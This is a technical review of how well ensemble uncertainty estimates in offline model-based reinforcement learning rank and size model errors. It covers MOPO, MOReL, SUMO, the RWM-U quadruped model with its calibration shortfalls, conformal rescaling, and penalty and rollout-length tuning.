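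| Ensemble variance | 0.82 / 0.67 | 0.79 / 0.59 | 0.60 / 0.49 | 0.77 / 0.55 |
| Max pairwise difference (MOReL) | 0.79 / 0.62 | 0.77 / 0.57 | 0.58 / 0.52 | 0.75 / 0.55 |
| Max aleatoric (MOPO) | 0.78 / 0.55 | 0.71 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.73 / 0.48 |
| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 / 0.14 | 0.36 / 0.12 | 0.04 / 0.07 | 0.50 / 0.16 |
| Leave-one-out KL | 0.03 / 0.11 | 0.11 / 0.08 | −0.02 / 0.06 | 0.22 / 0.10 |

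If uncertainty and error follow a joint Gaussian distribution after suitable rescaling, the transition with the higher uncertainty also has the larger error in about 81% of random pairs at ρ = 0.82 and about 72% at ρ = 0.61. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The ensemble standard deviation has the highest ρ, or ties for the highest, in all four settings, but its lead over the measures in MOPO and MOReL is small. The result for MOPO's measure partly answers the NeurIPS reviewer's objection, since the predicted variances evidently contain information about the model's own errors.

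For the four better measures, the standard deviation across the twelve random seeds is at most 0.03, so the averages are stable when training is repeated. A measure could still do poorly on one of the five datasets and have a good average.

Leave-one-out KL and log-likelihood variance mostly fail to put errors in the right order, though log-likelihood variance reaches a moderate ρ of 0.50 on exploitative Hopper rollouts. Lu and colleagues point out that likelihoods are known to be sensitive, and that Rafailov and colleagues designed the log-likelihood measure for a compressed state with well-behaved dynamics. Leave-one-out KL comes from online learning, which has far less data.

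Lu and colleagues also correlated the measures in the Transfer test with the negative log-likelihood of the true next state, the quantity that training minimises. The ensemble standard deviation reaches a ρ of 0.93 on HalfCheetah and 0.89 on Hopper. This is not independent support, because the negative log-likelihood contains the logarithm of the predicted variance and so will tend to rise with any measure that includes that variance. The max pairwise difference ignores the predicted variances, and its ρ is 0.79 on both robots, almost the same as with squared error.

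Adding models does not reliably improve the ranking of errors. Lu and colleagues found that the best number of models depends on the robot, the dataset and the measure. A larger ensemble can raise ρ while lowering r, especially with MOPO's measure.

### The drop on HalfCheetah

On HalfCheetah, ρ is 0.20 to 0.22 lower on the exploitative rollouts than on the Transfer test for the four better measures. On Hopper, it hardly changes. Lu and colleagues conclude that detecting the kind of error that arises in offline model-based learning needs further work.

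We would expect such a drop, because an exploitative policy favors transitions on which the model is too optimistic, whether or not the ensemble is uncertain about them. Its rollouts therefore contain errors with low ensemble uncertainty, which would be rare in a logged dataset.

This matters in practice because someone with a truly offline problem has no simulator in which to replay imagined states, so they can only run something like the Transfer test. They can hold back the data from one of the policies that produced their dataset, train on the rest, and see how well the uncertainty ranks the errors on the held-back data. On HalfCheetah, this test would have made the uncertainty seem better at ranking errors than it was on imagined states.

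Even the True Model-Based test may overestimate how well the measures order errors, because its policies were trained without a penalty. Training on the penalised reward would encourage a policy to exploit weaknesses in the uncertainty measure. But the penalty also keeps the policy closer to the data, where the errors are smaller. We can't tell from this experiment which effect is stronger.

I would not draw strong conclusions from the drop itself, though, because it appears on only one of the two robots and has other possible causes.

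The median error on HalfCheetah's medium-expert data did not grow along the rollouts as it did on the other datasets, which suggests that the policy trained on that data failed to exploit its model. A narrower range of errors is harder to put in order, which would lower ρ even for an equally informative measure. The clip may also have lowered ρ. Hopper's software limits reported velocities to the range from −10 to 10, but HalfCheetah's does not, and a HalfCheetah expert runs at about 12 metres per second. If the clip applied to every state in its raw units, it would have altered the states recorded during ordinary fast running and added errors that no measure could predict.

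### COMBO's contrary finding

In COMBO, Yu and colleagues reach the much more negative conclusion that MOPO's uncertainty measure cannot accurately predict the true model error. They tested the measure on two tasks that require new behaviour. In halfcheetah-jump, the data come from a robot learning to run, but the task rewards jumping as high as possible. In ant-angle, the data come from a four-legged robot learning to run forward, but the task rewards running at a 30-degree angle. Yu and colleagues rescaled the uncertainty and the model error to lie between 0 and 1, fitted a straight line to predict one from the other, and drew their conclusion from the plots.

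This result and the ρ of 0.58 to 0.78 for the same measure can both be true, because ρ measures rank order and a straight line tests the linear relation. MOPO's measure has the lowest r of the four better measures in every setting that Lu and colleagues tried. Its r of 0.41 to 0.55 means that a straight line explains only 17% to 30% of the variation in squared error, so a plot of such data would also make the measure look like a failure.

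A measure can rank errors perfectly even if its relationship to them is far from linear. Suppose five transitions have uncertainties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and errors of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Spearman's ρ is 1, but Pearson's r is only 0.76, and the best-fitting straight line predicts a negative error for the least uncertain transition.

The tasks may also be harder. Jumping takes the robot further from its data than better running does, and the ranking plausibly gets worse there as well. But COMBO shows the fit only in a figure, without coefficients, so we can't tell how bad it was, and neither paper gives a rank correlation for these two tasks. Yu and colleagues also tested only one measure, which wasn't the ensemble standard deviation that did best for Lu and colleagues.

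COMBO is designed to work without uncertainty estimates, so a poor result for those estimates supports its approach. Lu and colleagues had the opposite interest, since their paper improves a method that depends on such estimates. However, they give far more detail, with six measures, two kinds of test data and numerical results. COMBO's figure is reasonable evidence that the size of MOPO's measure is a poor guide to the size of the error on these tasks, but it is weak evidence about how well the measure puts errors in order.

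MOPO's returns on the two tasks also suggest that its penalty was of some use there. MOPO scored 4,017 on halfcheetah-jump and 2,531 on ant-angle, while the best logged episodes scored 1,809 and 2,312, respectively. COMBO scored higher than MOPO on both tasks, at 5,309 and 2,777. These returns depend on much besides the uncertainty measure, so they can't establish how well it ranks errors.

### Searching the data instead of comparing models

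Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, in *SUMO* (2025), keep the ensemble for making predictions but take the uncertainty from the dataset. For each imagined transition they search for the most similar logged one, and the further away it is, the higher the uncertainty:

u(s, a, s′) = log(1 + distance from (s, a, s′) to the nearest logged transition).

Here s′ is the predicted next state, and the three vectors are joined into one before the search. The formula comes from the cross-entropy between the model's dynamics and the true dynamics, which is large when the model predicts outcomes that are improbable under the true dynamics. The true probabilities are unknown, so Qiao and colleagues replace them with the density of the logged transitions. They estimate that density from the distance to the nearest neighbour, which is short where the data are dense.

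Their test resembles the True Model-Based one. On each dataset they trained a policy in the model without a penalty, started 100 rollouts from random logged states, and ran each for 100 steps. They replayed the resulting 10,000 transitions in the real environment and correlated each measure with the distance between the predicted and true next states. They report results for 15 datasets, including Walker2d, which Lu and colleagues left out of their correlations. Averaging over the five datasets for each robot gives these values of ρ:

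| Robot | Max aleatoric | Max pairwise difference | Leave-one-out KL | SUMO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Hopper | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Walker2d | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.82 |

For the ensemble measures, these results are a useful independent replication. The Hopper averages are close to the 0.73 and 0.75 that Lu and colleagues found on exploitative rollouts, and leave-one-out KL is again nearly useless for ranking errors. On HalfCheetah, the two better ensemble measures score clearly above the 0.58 that Lu and colleagues reported for both. Qiao and colleagues did not select the most exploitative policies, so the difference is consistent with exploitation weakening the ranking. But they also used version v2 of the datasets, whereas Lu and colleagues used v0.

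The values of r are also higher, averaging 0.63 for max aleatoric and 0.64 for the pairwise difference. This is probably at least partly because Qiao and colleagues did not square the distance in their error measure.

SUMO has the highest ρ on 11 of the 15 datasets. Its average lead over the pairwise difference is 0.12, but the comparison leaves out the ensemble standard deviation, which beat the pairwise difference by 0.03 to 0.04 on the exploitative rollouts of Lu and colleagues. The same margin here would close about a third of the gap.

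Most of SUMO's advantage comes from including the predicted next state in the search. On six datasets, ρ averages 0.83 when the search uses the state, action and predicted next state. Without the predicted next state, it drops to 0.63, below the ensemble measures used by MOPO (0.69) and MOReL (0.70) on the same datasets. So distance from familiar states and actions alone is a worse guide to error than an ensemble.

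The predicted next state helps because SUMO can compare it with logged outcomes. Suppose the data contain a push that leaves Hopper's torso at 1.2 metres, and all the models predict 2.4 metres for almost the same push. Their disagreement is zero, and the state and action are familiar, but the nearest logged transition ends 1.2 metres lower. SUMO can therefore detect some errors that all the models share, which no formula based only on the models' outputs could do.

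Far from the training data, SUMO has no similar transitions to compare a prediction with, so it assigns high uncertainty whether or not the prediction is correct. Lu and colleagues show a Hopper rollout in which the model is wrong at one point despite transitions that closely resemble the training data, and accurate at another point far from the data. A distance-based penalty would discourage a policy from using those accurate predictions.

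The result also depends on how well plain distance suits the task. Tennenholtz and Mannor (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, had already used nearest neighbours, with a learned distance that reflects how much the predicted next state changes between two points. In their experiments, plain distance between the model's internal representations worked reasonably well on many of the D4RL robot datasets but distinctly worse on simulated driving. They compared only the returns of the resulting policies, so their results don't show which distance ranks errors best.

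### Results outside D4RL

The ranking is also accurate for a model of a four-legged robot, where *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) reports a ρ of 0.90 over 100-step predictions. As with the D4RL robots, its state consists of physical quantities such as joint angles and velocities.

The results are less encouraging for latent world models, which predict a compressed internal representation, often learned from camera images. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, found that ensemble disagreement ranks errors well only near the training data. Adding a measure of how well the training data cover a situation, with the formula fixed in advance, made the ranking worse on new kinds of data, while disagreement alone remained informative. Closeness to the data may therefore not help elsewhere, even though SUMO used it successfully on three robots.

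In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) describe one way disagreement can mislead in such models. They studied the type of latent model used by Dreamer, a family of algorithms that learn from images, on four simulated control tasks. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, the model tended to pull it back towards familiar ones. Disagreement then fell, even though the imagined robot no longer matched the real one. By contrast, an ensemble that predicted HalfCheetah's physical state gave unstable predictions with high uncertainty. The researchers caution that their comparison of these rollouts is qualitative.

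Low disagreement after a rollout returns to familiar states isn't necessarily wrong, since the model may predict each further step correctly from its current state. The error is in the steps that took the rollout there. A penalty on single steps can still work if disagreement is high enough during those steps, but a policy that gets through them with little penalty can then collect reward in states it would never have reached in the real environment. Berger and colleagues found that the model overestimated returns when the familiar states had high rewards.

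Another negative result, from *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026), concerns danger rather than model error. Wang trained an ensemble of three models for a simulated robot that must avoid fixed and moving obstacles, some of them hidden from view. Disagreement had a linear correlation of only 0.108 with closeness to a collision, and penalising it raised the collision rate from 26% to 34%. Wang limits the conclusion to settings where the robot can't observe everything and the costs are abrupt. The result is consistent with the correlations on D4RL, because an ensemble can be certain of a dangerous outcome. If a robot is driving straight at a wall and every model correctly predicts the crash, disagreement and model error are both low.

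## Whether the uncertainty has the right size

An ensemble's uncertainties can rank errors well and still be the wrong size. The most direct test comes from a learned model of a four-legged robot. The ensemble's uncertainty was much too small even one step ahead. Over 100-step forecasts, only 4.6% of the errors fell within one standard deviation, compared with 68% for a correct Gaussian estimate. The test covers one robot and one dataset, but it also revealed several causes of the underestimate that are easy to look for in other ensembles.

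### The ensemble and the test

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) introduced the model, called RWM-U in later versions of the paper. It predicts the motion of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, 50 times per second. Each state has 45 numbers, which give the body's velocity and rotation, the direction of gravity, and the position, velocity and torque of 12 joints. An action sets a target position for each joint.

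RWM-U takes the last 32 states and actions as input. A recurrent network, the trunk, compresses this history into a single vector. Five small networks, the heads, each turn that vector into a mean and a variance for the next state. The model averages the five means and uses the result as its next input, so it can run for hundreds of steps on its own predictions.

The uncertainty is the disagreement between the five heads, measured as the standard deviation of their means. The paper's formula gives the variance instead, but the released code computes the standard deviation, and the first author has confirmed that this was the intention. As in MOPO, training subtracts λ times the uncertainty from the reward.

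Li and colleagues plotted the disagreement and the prediction error along a forecast. They concluded that disagreement closely follows error and that this justifies using disagreement as a "trust metric". They gave neither a correlation coefficient nor a coverage figure. The second version of the paper adds the claim that uncertainty is "effectively propagated over long horizons".

Joyjeet Singh, an independent researcher, tested these claims in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* using ten 20-second episodes of one robot walking on flat ground with one gait. Each episode yields two non-overlapping trajectories of 400 steps, for 20 trajectories in total. The model receives the first 32 steps of each trajectory as history, and its forecast is checked against the other 368. Overlapping windows would have produced thousands of data points but little extra evidence.

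Singh tested two kinds of model. One is the trained checkpoint that Li and colleagues released. Nobody recorded its training data, so it may have been trained on all ten episodes. The others are models that Singh rebuilt from the papers and the code. Their losses and gradients match the released code exactly. Singh trained them on eight episodes and tested them on the other two, in five rounds, so that each episode was held out once. Their training sets had about 8,000 transitions, whereas Li and colleagues list 6 million for their model. Some comparisons use only one round, and therefore only four trajectories, which is too few for any difference to reach statistical significance.

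Singh also set 35 decision rules in a time-stamped record to keep the results from influencing the analysis. One rule turned out to postdate its data, and Singh withdrew the claim that it came first. Singh trained no policy, so the study measures the uncertainty itself but not how its flaws would affect a policy.

### The ranking against free alternatives

The released checkpoint's ρ of 0.90 over 100-step forecasts needs a baseline. Errors accumulate over a forecast, so simply counting the steps so far would also rank them fairly well, without an ensemble. Ensemble disagreement ranked errors better than the step count at every horizon of 8 steps or more. It also did so for the rebuilt models on unseen episodes, at all four horizons tested.

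The model's step size, the change in state it predicts from one step to the next, is a harder baseline to beat. Over the full 368-step forecasts, the linear correlation with error was 0.14 higher for disagreement than for step size, but 20 trajectories are too few to reliably detect a lead smaller than 0.29. With rank correlations, the lead was 0.31 and clearly above zero. Singh then cut the episodes into 70 shorter pieces with 100-step forecasts, where the correlation with error was r = 0.68 for disagreement and r = 0.40 for step size. Disagreement is therefore probably the better signal, but all of these comparisons use the released checkpoint, possibly on its own training data.

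Much of the correlation comes from differences between whole forecasts. Over 368 steps, r is 0.61 when all the points are pooled. It rises to 0.88 when each trajectory counts as one point, with its disagreement and error averaged. It falls to 0.42 when Singh removes both the differences between trajectories and the general growth of error with time. Disagreement is better at identifying which forecasts go wrong than when they go wrong. A penalty on individual steps needs some ability to identify when, and the data were not sufficient to establish that ability over 8 and 32 steps.

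### How far the spread falls short

The size of the uncertainty is a different matter. For the released checkpoint, Singh found:

| Forecast length (steps) | Errors within one standard deviation | Average error ÷ average spread | Multiplier that restores 68% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2% | 8.3 | 6.3–6.8 |
| 8 | 10.0% | 15.1 | 10.4–12.4 |
| 32 | 7.0% | 22.6 | 16.4–18.8 |
| 100 | 4.6% | 33.4 | 28.9–31.9 |
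| 368 | 3.6% | 34.4 | 40.3–43.0 |

"Spread" here is the standard deviation of the five means. The third column would be 0.80 for a correct Gaussian estimate, because a Gaussian's average absolute error is 0.80 standard deviations. Each row pools every step up to the stated length. The multipliers are ranges because Singh computed each one ten times, leaving out a different episode each time.

The first row is the cleanest test because, at one step, the model starts from a true state and has no earlier errors to carry forward. Its mean squared error was 174 times what the spread implied (95% interval 82 to 255), which makes the root-mean-square error about 13 times the spread. The multiplier for coverage is lower, at about 6.6, because squaring gives the largest errors more influence. Singh checked each of the 45 numbers in the state separately and found the shortfall spread fairly evenly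 across them, so a few badly modelled quantities don't explain it.

The spread underestimated error less in the rebuilt models than in the released checkpoint. Their squared error at one step was 7.6 times what the spread implied with five heads on one trunk, and 2.6 times with five completely separate models. Both figures come from the same four trajectories, so comparing them isolates the effect of separate training better than comparing 2.6 with the released checkpoint's 174, since the checkpoint differs from the rebuilt models in other ways too.

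A more accurate model can have a less well-calibrated error estimate. The released checkpoint has the worst shortfall, even though its one-step predictions on those four trajectories (which it may have trained on) were more than twice as accurate as those of the rebuilt single models. One plausible explanation is that more training reduced the disagreement between the heads faster than it reduced their error in predicting the robot's behavior.

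### Whether the penalty weight can absorb the shortfall

A larger λ can correct a spread that is too small by a constant factor, but here the multiplier needed grows from about 6.6 at one step to about 31 over 100 steps. A multiplier fitted at one step gives 69% coverage at that step, but only 27% over 100 steps and 21% over 368. No single λ can therefore make this spread measure the true error of a long forecast.

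A penalty may not have to measure drift. Singh compares the forecast at step 100 with the recorded trajectory, so the error includes the accumulated effect of errors in the previous 99 steps. MOPO's bound concerns only the new error at each step, so an uncertainty estimate that stays flat while drift accumulates could still satisfy it. Singh makes the same distinction and judges the penalty by the one-step result.

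Measured that way, the spread is still far too small, but we don't know whether it is too small by a constant factor. To find out, we would have to replay the imagined states as Lu and colleagues did, and recorded walking data don't allow that. A λ about seven times larger might be a good correction along the whole forecast or only near the data.

Singh also considered a more direct test, comparing the penalty with the model's error in predicted return. That test was impossible because the reward depends on the walking speed the operator commanded from the robot, which the released data omit.

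### Heads on a shared trunk

The spread is small partly because the five members share a trunk. About 89% of each member's parameters are common to all five, and every head receives the same vector from the trunk. The heads can map that vector to different predictions, but their disagreement can't reflect information the trunk has left out. For example, if one foot starts to slip and the trunk's summary of the last 32 steps contains no trace of it, all five heads will predict a normal stride with little disagreement.

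Replacing the shared trunk with five separately trained models cut the ratio of error to spread over 100-step forecasts from 10.5 to 5.2 and raised coverage from 8% to 15%. These results come from four unseen trajectories. Across all 20, with ensembles of only three separate models, the ratio fell by a factor of 1.8 and coverage rose by 6 percentage points.

Averaging five separate models makes the prediction more accurate, and this, rather than more realistic disagreement, accounts for about 29% of the improvement over 100 steps on a logarithmic scale. The separate models also have 3.5 times as many parameters in total. When Singh used smaller models to match the parameter count, the ratio still improved by a factor of 1.8, but four trajectories were too few to confirm it. Sharing a trunk probably reduces the spread, though its exact contribution is uncertain.

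MOPO and MOReL train separate networks, so this problem doesn't apply to them. The result for separate models is the closer comparison, and it is encouraging but not quite good enough. The squared error is 2.6 times what the spread predicts, so the typical error is about 1.6 times the spread. Some of this gap may come from mistakes that all the models share.

### Forecasts that restart from the average

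The second cause explains why the shortfall grows. For example, two models might forecast the height of the robot's body, one predicting that it rises by 1 millimetre per step and the other that it stays level. If each continues from its own predictions, they are 100 millimetres apart after 100 steps, but if both restart from their average after every step, they are only 1 millimetre apart at step 100. By then the averaged forecast has risen by 50 millimetres, which is all error if the robot actually stays level.

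RWM-U's evaluation code works in the second way. Singh changed it so that each member continued from its own predictions, and coverage over 100 steps rose sharply:

| Ensemble of five | Trajectories | All restart from the average | Each continues separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released checkpoint, shared trunk | 20 | 4.6% | 33% |
| Rebuilt, shared trunk | 4 | 8% | 46% |
| Rebuilt, separate models | 4 | 15% | 60% |

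Combining separate models with separate forecasts came close to the 68% target, but did worse in the larger test on 20 unseen trajectories, where ensembles of three separate models reached 48%.

These results contradict the claim that RWM-U propagates uncertainty effectively over long horizons, at least for the averaged forecasts that Li and colleagues describe. The released code for training a policy instead uses one ensemble member to produce each simulated trajectory, and Singh did not test that method.

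Separate forecasts are not automatically a better basis for a penalty. Their disagreement at step 100 includes the disagreement from all earlier steps, so subtracting it from the reward at every step would penalize the policy repeatedly for the same early disagreement. It would be more natural to use it to measure total drift, for instance to decide when a simulated trajectory is no longer reliable.

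### A variance that training drives to zero

Each head also predicts a standard deviation σ, which should describe the noise in the next state. In the released checkpoint, the average one-step error is 1,827 times σ. Li and colleagues interpret the low σ as a sign that the environment has little randomness. Singh shows that the training loss would have pushed σ towards zero anyway.

RWM-U's code does not use the standard loss for deep ensembles. Instead, it draws a random prediction μ + σε, where ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and penalises its squared distance from the true value y:

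(μ + σε − y)² = (μ − y)² + 2σε(μ − y) + σ²ε².

On average the middle term vanishes, because ε is as often positive as negative, and ε² equals 1. The expected loss is therefore

(μ − y)² + σ².

This loss is smallest at σ = 0, whatever the error. If the mean is wrong by 2 centimetres, the loss is 8 at σ = 2 centimetres and 4 at σ = 0. The standard loss would be smallest at σ = 2 centimetres. The code limits σ, but the lower limit can fall during training, and no term in the loss prevents that.

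The robot's data alone can't distinguish a collapsed σ from a nearly noiseless robot. Singh therefore trained the same kind of head on artificial data whose true noise varied by a factor of 25. With RWM-U's loss, σ was about 22 times too small and almost constant. The standard loss gave σ about the right level, but σ still captured only a small part of the variation in the noise.

The collapse does not affect RWM-U's penalty, because the code computes this variance but doesn't use it. But it removes a signal that can reveal errors shared by all members. MOPO's penalty uses only this signal, so it would be close to zero everywhere if applied to RWM-U.

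Restoring the standard loss only partly corrects the size of the uncertainty. In the rebuilt single models, it raised the coverage of σ from 12% to 43% at one step and from 2% to 10% over 100 steps. It made no clear difference to the coverage of the disagreement between separate models, which makes sense because the loss includes no comparison between models.

The mistake also appears to be uncommon. Singh checked 13 public code repositories. Ten used this type of head, and only one of those could train it with the faulty loss, as an option. The survey was a convenience sample, but it suggests the collapse is a problem to check for in a particular codebase rather than a general property of ensembles.

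### Rescaling with held-out errors

If the spread is too small by a measurable factor, we can correct it by multiplying it by that factor. To find the factor, we divide the actual error of each prediction by its spread, using data the model has not trained on. We then take the value that 68% of these ratios fall below and multiply later spreads by it.

In the invented Hopper example with five transitions, the ratios of error to uncertainty were 0.5, 1.5, 0.67, 2 and 1.8, so only two errors were within range. Multiplying every uncertainty by 1.8 brings four within range. That is 80%, the smallest share of five points that is at least 68%.

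This is a form of split conformal prediction, which can guarantee coverage without assuming that errors are Gaussian. The guarantee requires the new case to be exchangeable with the calibration cases, which roughly means that it comes from the same source and nothing distinguishes it from them. Average coverage then lies between the target and the target plus 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of independent calibration cases. Steps within an episode are not independent, so n is the number of episodes here. With a 68% target and nine calibration episodes, average coverage lies between 68% and 78%.

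Because RWM-U's shortfall grows with the length of the forecast, Singh fitted a separate multiplier for each length on nine episodes and tested it on the tenth. For the released checkpoint, this worked well at one standard deviation, with coverage between 68% and 69% at all six lengths. At two standard deviations, coverage over 100 steps was 84%, compared with 95% for a Gaussian.

The rescaled uncertainty therefore describes ordinary errors well but underestimates the frequency of large ones, which matter most for a method meant to prevent model exploitation. About 16% of errors lie beyond two standard deviations, more than three times the expected 5%.

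The results were also worse for models that had never seen the test episodes. For each held-out unit and length, Singh checked whether a multiplier brought coverage to within ten percentage points of the target. It did in 17 of 36 cases in the smaller test and 72 of 180 in the larger one. Average coverage over 100 steps in the larger test was 67%, almost exactly right, but only because cases that were too high offset cases that were too low. The rescaling failed by the rule fixed in advance.

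Multipliers did not carry over from one model to another either. Using the released checkpoint's multipliers on a rebuilt model, or the reverse, changed coverage by as much as 67.5 percentage points. Anyone using this method has to hold out whole episodes and refit the multipliers for each new model.

Model exploitation is a larger obstacle. A policy that exploits the model's errors reaches states that are not exchangeable with the logged data, so the guarantee for multipliers fitted on ordinary walking does not cover those states. Extending it to them would require real outcomes from the new policy, which are not available in offline learning.

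The correction may also have less effect than its size suggests. In a further test, Singh found that applying the multipliers did not change how the forecasts ranked by total penalty. The multipliers would still make the penalties larger relative to the reward, especially late in a forecast, and this could change which policy scores highest.

According to Singh's account, Malik, Kuleshov and colleagues recalibrated dynamics models in model-based reinforcement learning in 2019, before RWM-U, by adapting a 2018 method for ordinary regression. They argued that good uncertainties must be calibrated. The newer result shows that a model can be calibrated on average, at one standard deviation, and still be unreliable in particular situations and for large errors.

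### Calibrating values and policy comparisons

*UNIQ* applies conformal calibration to a different quantity. It builds on implicit Q-learning, an offline method that has no dynamics model and instead learns a value function V(s), an estimate of the return from state s onwards. UNIQ's uncertainty is the disagreement between several value functions. To find its scale, the method takes held-out transitions and computes

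|r + γV(s′) − V(s)|,

the mismatch between the value of a state and the reward plus the discounted value of the state that followed. It then divides the disagreement by a high quantile of these mismatches. If the quantile is 2 and the value functions disagree by 0.5 at some state, the rescaled uncertainty is 0.25.

The step uses the same divisor for every state, so it can't correct a shortfall that varies from state to state. The paper describes it as a global rescaling without a guarantee for individual states. A small mismatch also doesn't prove that the values are right, since a value function can be consistent from one logged step to the next and still be wrong about the eventual return.

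Even so, roughly correcting the scale can have a large effect. In a test with one random seed, the score on Hopper medium-replay was 59.3 with the calibration step and 16.1 without it. UNIQ's pessimism weight still had to be tuned for different tasks after calibration.

*Offline Policy Comparison with Confidence* (Koul, Phielipp and Fern, 2022) also tests whether the confidence of an ensemble of dynamics models indicates when its conclusions about policies are reliable. Its benchmark uses the D4RL robots and some simulated mazes. The task is to predict which of two policies will earn more reward over the next 10 to 50 steps from given starting states. In the standard version, 100 dynamics models each simulate both policies. The majority prediction is the answer, and the size of the majority is the confidence. The benchmark excludes comparisons where the returns differ by less than 10 points.

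On HalfCheetah, the majority vote of the 100 models was wrong on 36% to 39% of the questions, depending on the dataset. A useful confidence score would let us keep only the most reliable answers, say the top fifth. In most cases this was impossible because more than half of the questions shared the highest confidence value. Presumably, all 100 models gave the same answer to each of these questions.

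Koul and colleagues also found similar results whichever dataset the models were trained on, even though the datasets cover very different behaviour. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the questions range so widely over the state space that they are difficult for models trained on any of the datasets. The experiment is older than RWM-U and measures the order of confidence values, not their coverage. But it shows that increasing an ensemble from five models to 100 does not by itself produce a finely graded estimate of uncertainty.

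## Penalty weight, rollout length and tuning against the real environment

MOPO's scores depend heavily on four settings: the penalty weight λ, the rollout length h, the number of models N and the uncertainty measure. When Lu and colleagues tuned all four on each of twelve D4RL datasets, the mean score rose from 34.2 to 65.2. However, they almost certainly chose the settings by comparing returns in the real environment, which an offline user doesn't have. The higher score therefore shows that a good penalty exists, but not that an offline user could have found it from the logged data.

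### How the settings depend on one another

The penalty on a transition is λu, so anything that changes the typical size of u also changes the right λ. In the earlier example of three models that disagree, a λ of 5 with the max pairwise difference gives the same penalty as a λ of about 10.6 with the ensemble standard deviation or 16.7 with max aleatoric. These ratios vary between transitions, so a λ tuned for one measure can't be converted exactly for another. Adding models tends to raise the measures that take a maximum, which then need a smaller λ.

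The rollout length h changes which states the policy visits in the model, but not the value of u for a given state and action. With h = 5, the simulated data stay within five steps of a logged state. The policy can still learn to account for later rewards, because SAC estimates the return beyond the end of the rollout. With h = 50, the policy trains on many more of the states that its own behaviour leads to, but it also has more chances to find states where the model is badly wrong.

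Lu and colleagues found that the median error usually rose with the number of simulated steps, but in individual rollouts the error came in sudden spikes, after which the model could return to accurate predictions. If each step had a 2% chance of a spike, independently of the others, a 5-step rollout would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one, and a 50-step rollout about 64%. Longer rollouts benefit the policy if the penalty is high enough at the spikes that the policy learns to avoid them. Otherwise, they give the policy more opportunities to exploit the model.

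Longer rollouts should therefore usually go with a larger λ, and Lu and colleagues report that this combination typically improves performance. Very short rollouts can hide a poor uncertainty measure, because the policy rarely gets far enough from the data for the penalty to matter.

Yu and colleagues originally tuned MOPO with a small search. For each dataset, they tried values of 1 and 5 for both the penalty weight λ and the rollout length h, and reported the best final performance among the four combinations. On two datasets they used a different λ (0.5 or 2) because it worked better. On the ant-angle task, they used h = 25.

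### A search over all four settings

Lu and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose which settings to try next. The search covered all six uncertainty measures, λ from 1 to 100, h from 1 to 50 and N from 1 to 15. It began with 20 random settings and ran four trials in parallel, training each candidate for 300 epochs with one random seed. For the final scores, they trained for 1,000 epochs with four seeds and averaged over the last ten epochs.

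One search took about 200 hours on a single graphics card. At that rate, searching on all twelve datasets would take 2,400 hours, or 100 days.

The results on the three mixed (medium-replay) datasets show how much the chosen settings varied:

| Dataset | MOPO's λ, h | MOPO's score | Measure found | λ found | h found | N found | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1, 5 | 52.8 | ensemble variance | 0.96 | 37 | 11 | 58.0 |
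| Hopper | 1, 5 | 66.7 | max aleatoric | 5.90 | 5 | 7 | 90.8 |
| Walker2d | 1, 1 | 37.6 | ensemble standard deviation | 2.48 | 47 | 13 | 65.8 |

MOPO's scores here come from Lu and colleagues' own implementation, run with the original settings.

Across the twelve datasets, the chosen λ ranged from 0.21 to 39, h from 5 to 47 and N from 6 to 13. The search selected the ensemble standard deviation for six datasets, and the ensemble variance and max aleatoric for three each. The largest gains were on the medium and medium-expert datasets.

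The two largest weights, 37 and 39, came with rollouts of 42 and 43 steps, as expected if longer rollouts need larger penalties. But on four other datasets the search selected rollouts of 37 to 47 steps with weights below 5. This doesn't refute the idea, because weights for different robots and measures aren't directly comparable, but it does mean that the table gives no simple rule for choosing settings on a new dataset.

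The Hopper row is the most informative because it uses the same measure, h and N as MOPO, so the gain of 24 points seems to come from raising λ from 1 to 5.9. Yet Yu and colleagues had already tried λ = 5 with h = 5 on this dataset and preferred λ = 1. Noise may explain much of this, since the standard deviation of MOPO's score here was 28 points. Lu and colleagues mark the gain as statistically significant, but their printed means and standard deviations, with four seeds each, give a t statistic of only about 1.6, which would not normally count as significant. The average gain over all twelve datasets is far too large to dismiss as noise.

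Lu and colleagues do not say explicitly how their search scored its candidates, but in their conclusion they look forward to methods that can assess a policy without querying the environment. This strongly suggests that their search used returns from the real environment.

Three of the paper's chosen weights (0.21, 0.96 and 0.99) are below its stated lower limit of 1. The settings listed for six datasets from Adroit, a set of tasks for a simulated robotic hand, also repeat six rows of the table for the walking robots. The three rows for the pen task match HalfCheetah's random, mixed and medium-expert rows, and the three for the hammer task match the same rows for Walker2d. Six separate searches would not arrive at the same weights to two decimal places, so either the wrong rows ended up in the table or Lu and colleagues reused the walking robots' settings. Either way, the Adroit table is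 not independent evidence for long rollouts or for the ensemble measures, although they present it as showing similar trends.

### One setting for every dataset

A second experiment by Lu and colleagues is closer to what an offline user could do. They ran all twelve datasets with ten models, the ensemble standard deviation, h = 20 and a λ that adjusts itself during training. The adjustment uses the function

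J(λ) = average of log λ × (Λ − λu),

where Λ is a fixed target, here 1. If we hold the bracket constant, the slope of J with respect to log λ is Λ minus the average penalty. The slope is zero when the average penalty equals the target. For example, if u averages 0.2, λ should settle at 5, and if a different ensemble gives an average of 0.5, λ should settle at 2.

λ must rise when the average penalty is below the target. Minimising J, as printed, would move λ the wrong way if u stayed fixed, so the sign is probably a misprint. In the experiments, λ started at 1 and tended to settle within 50 epochs.

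This rule removes differences in scale between measures, ensembles and tasks. It can also correct an uncertainty that is too small by the same factor everywhere. But it doesn't distinguish an accurate ensemble from an overconfident one. If both have an average u of 0.2, both get λ = 5, even if one ensemble's errors are ten times larger. Λ also still has to be chosen, and the right value depends on the size of the rewards.

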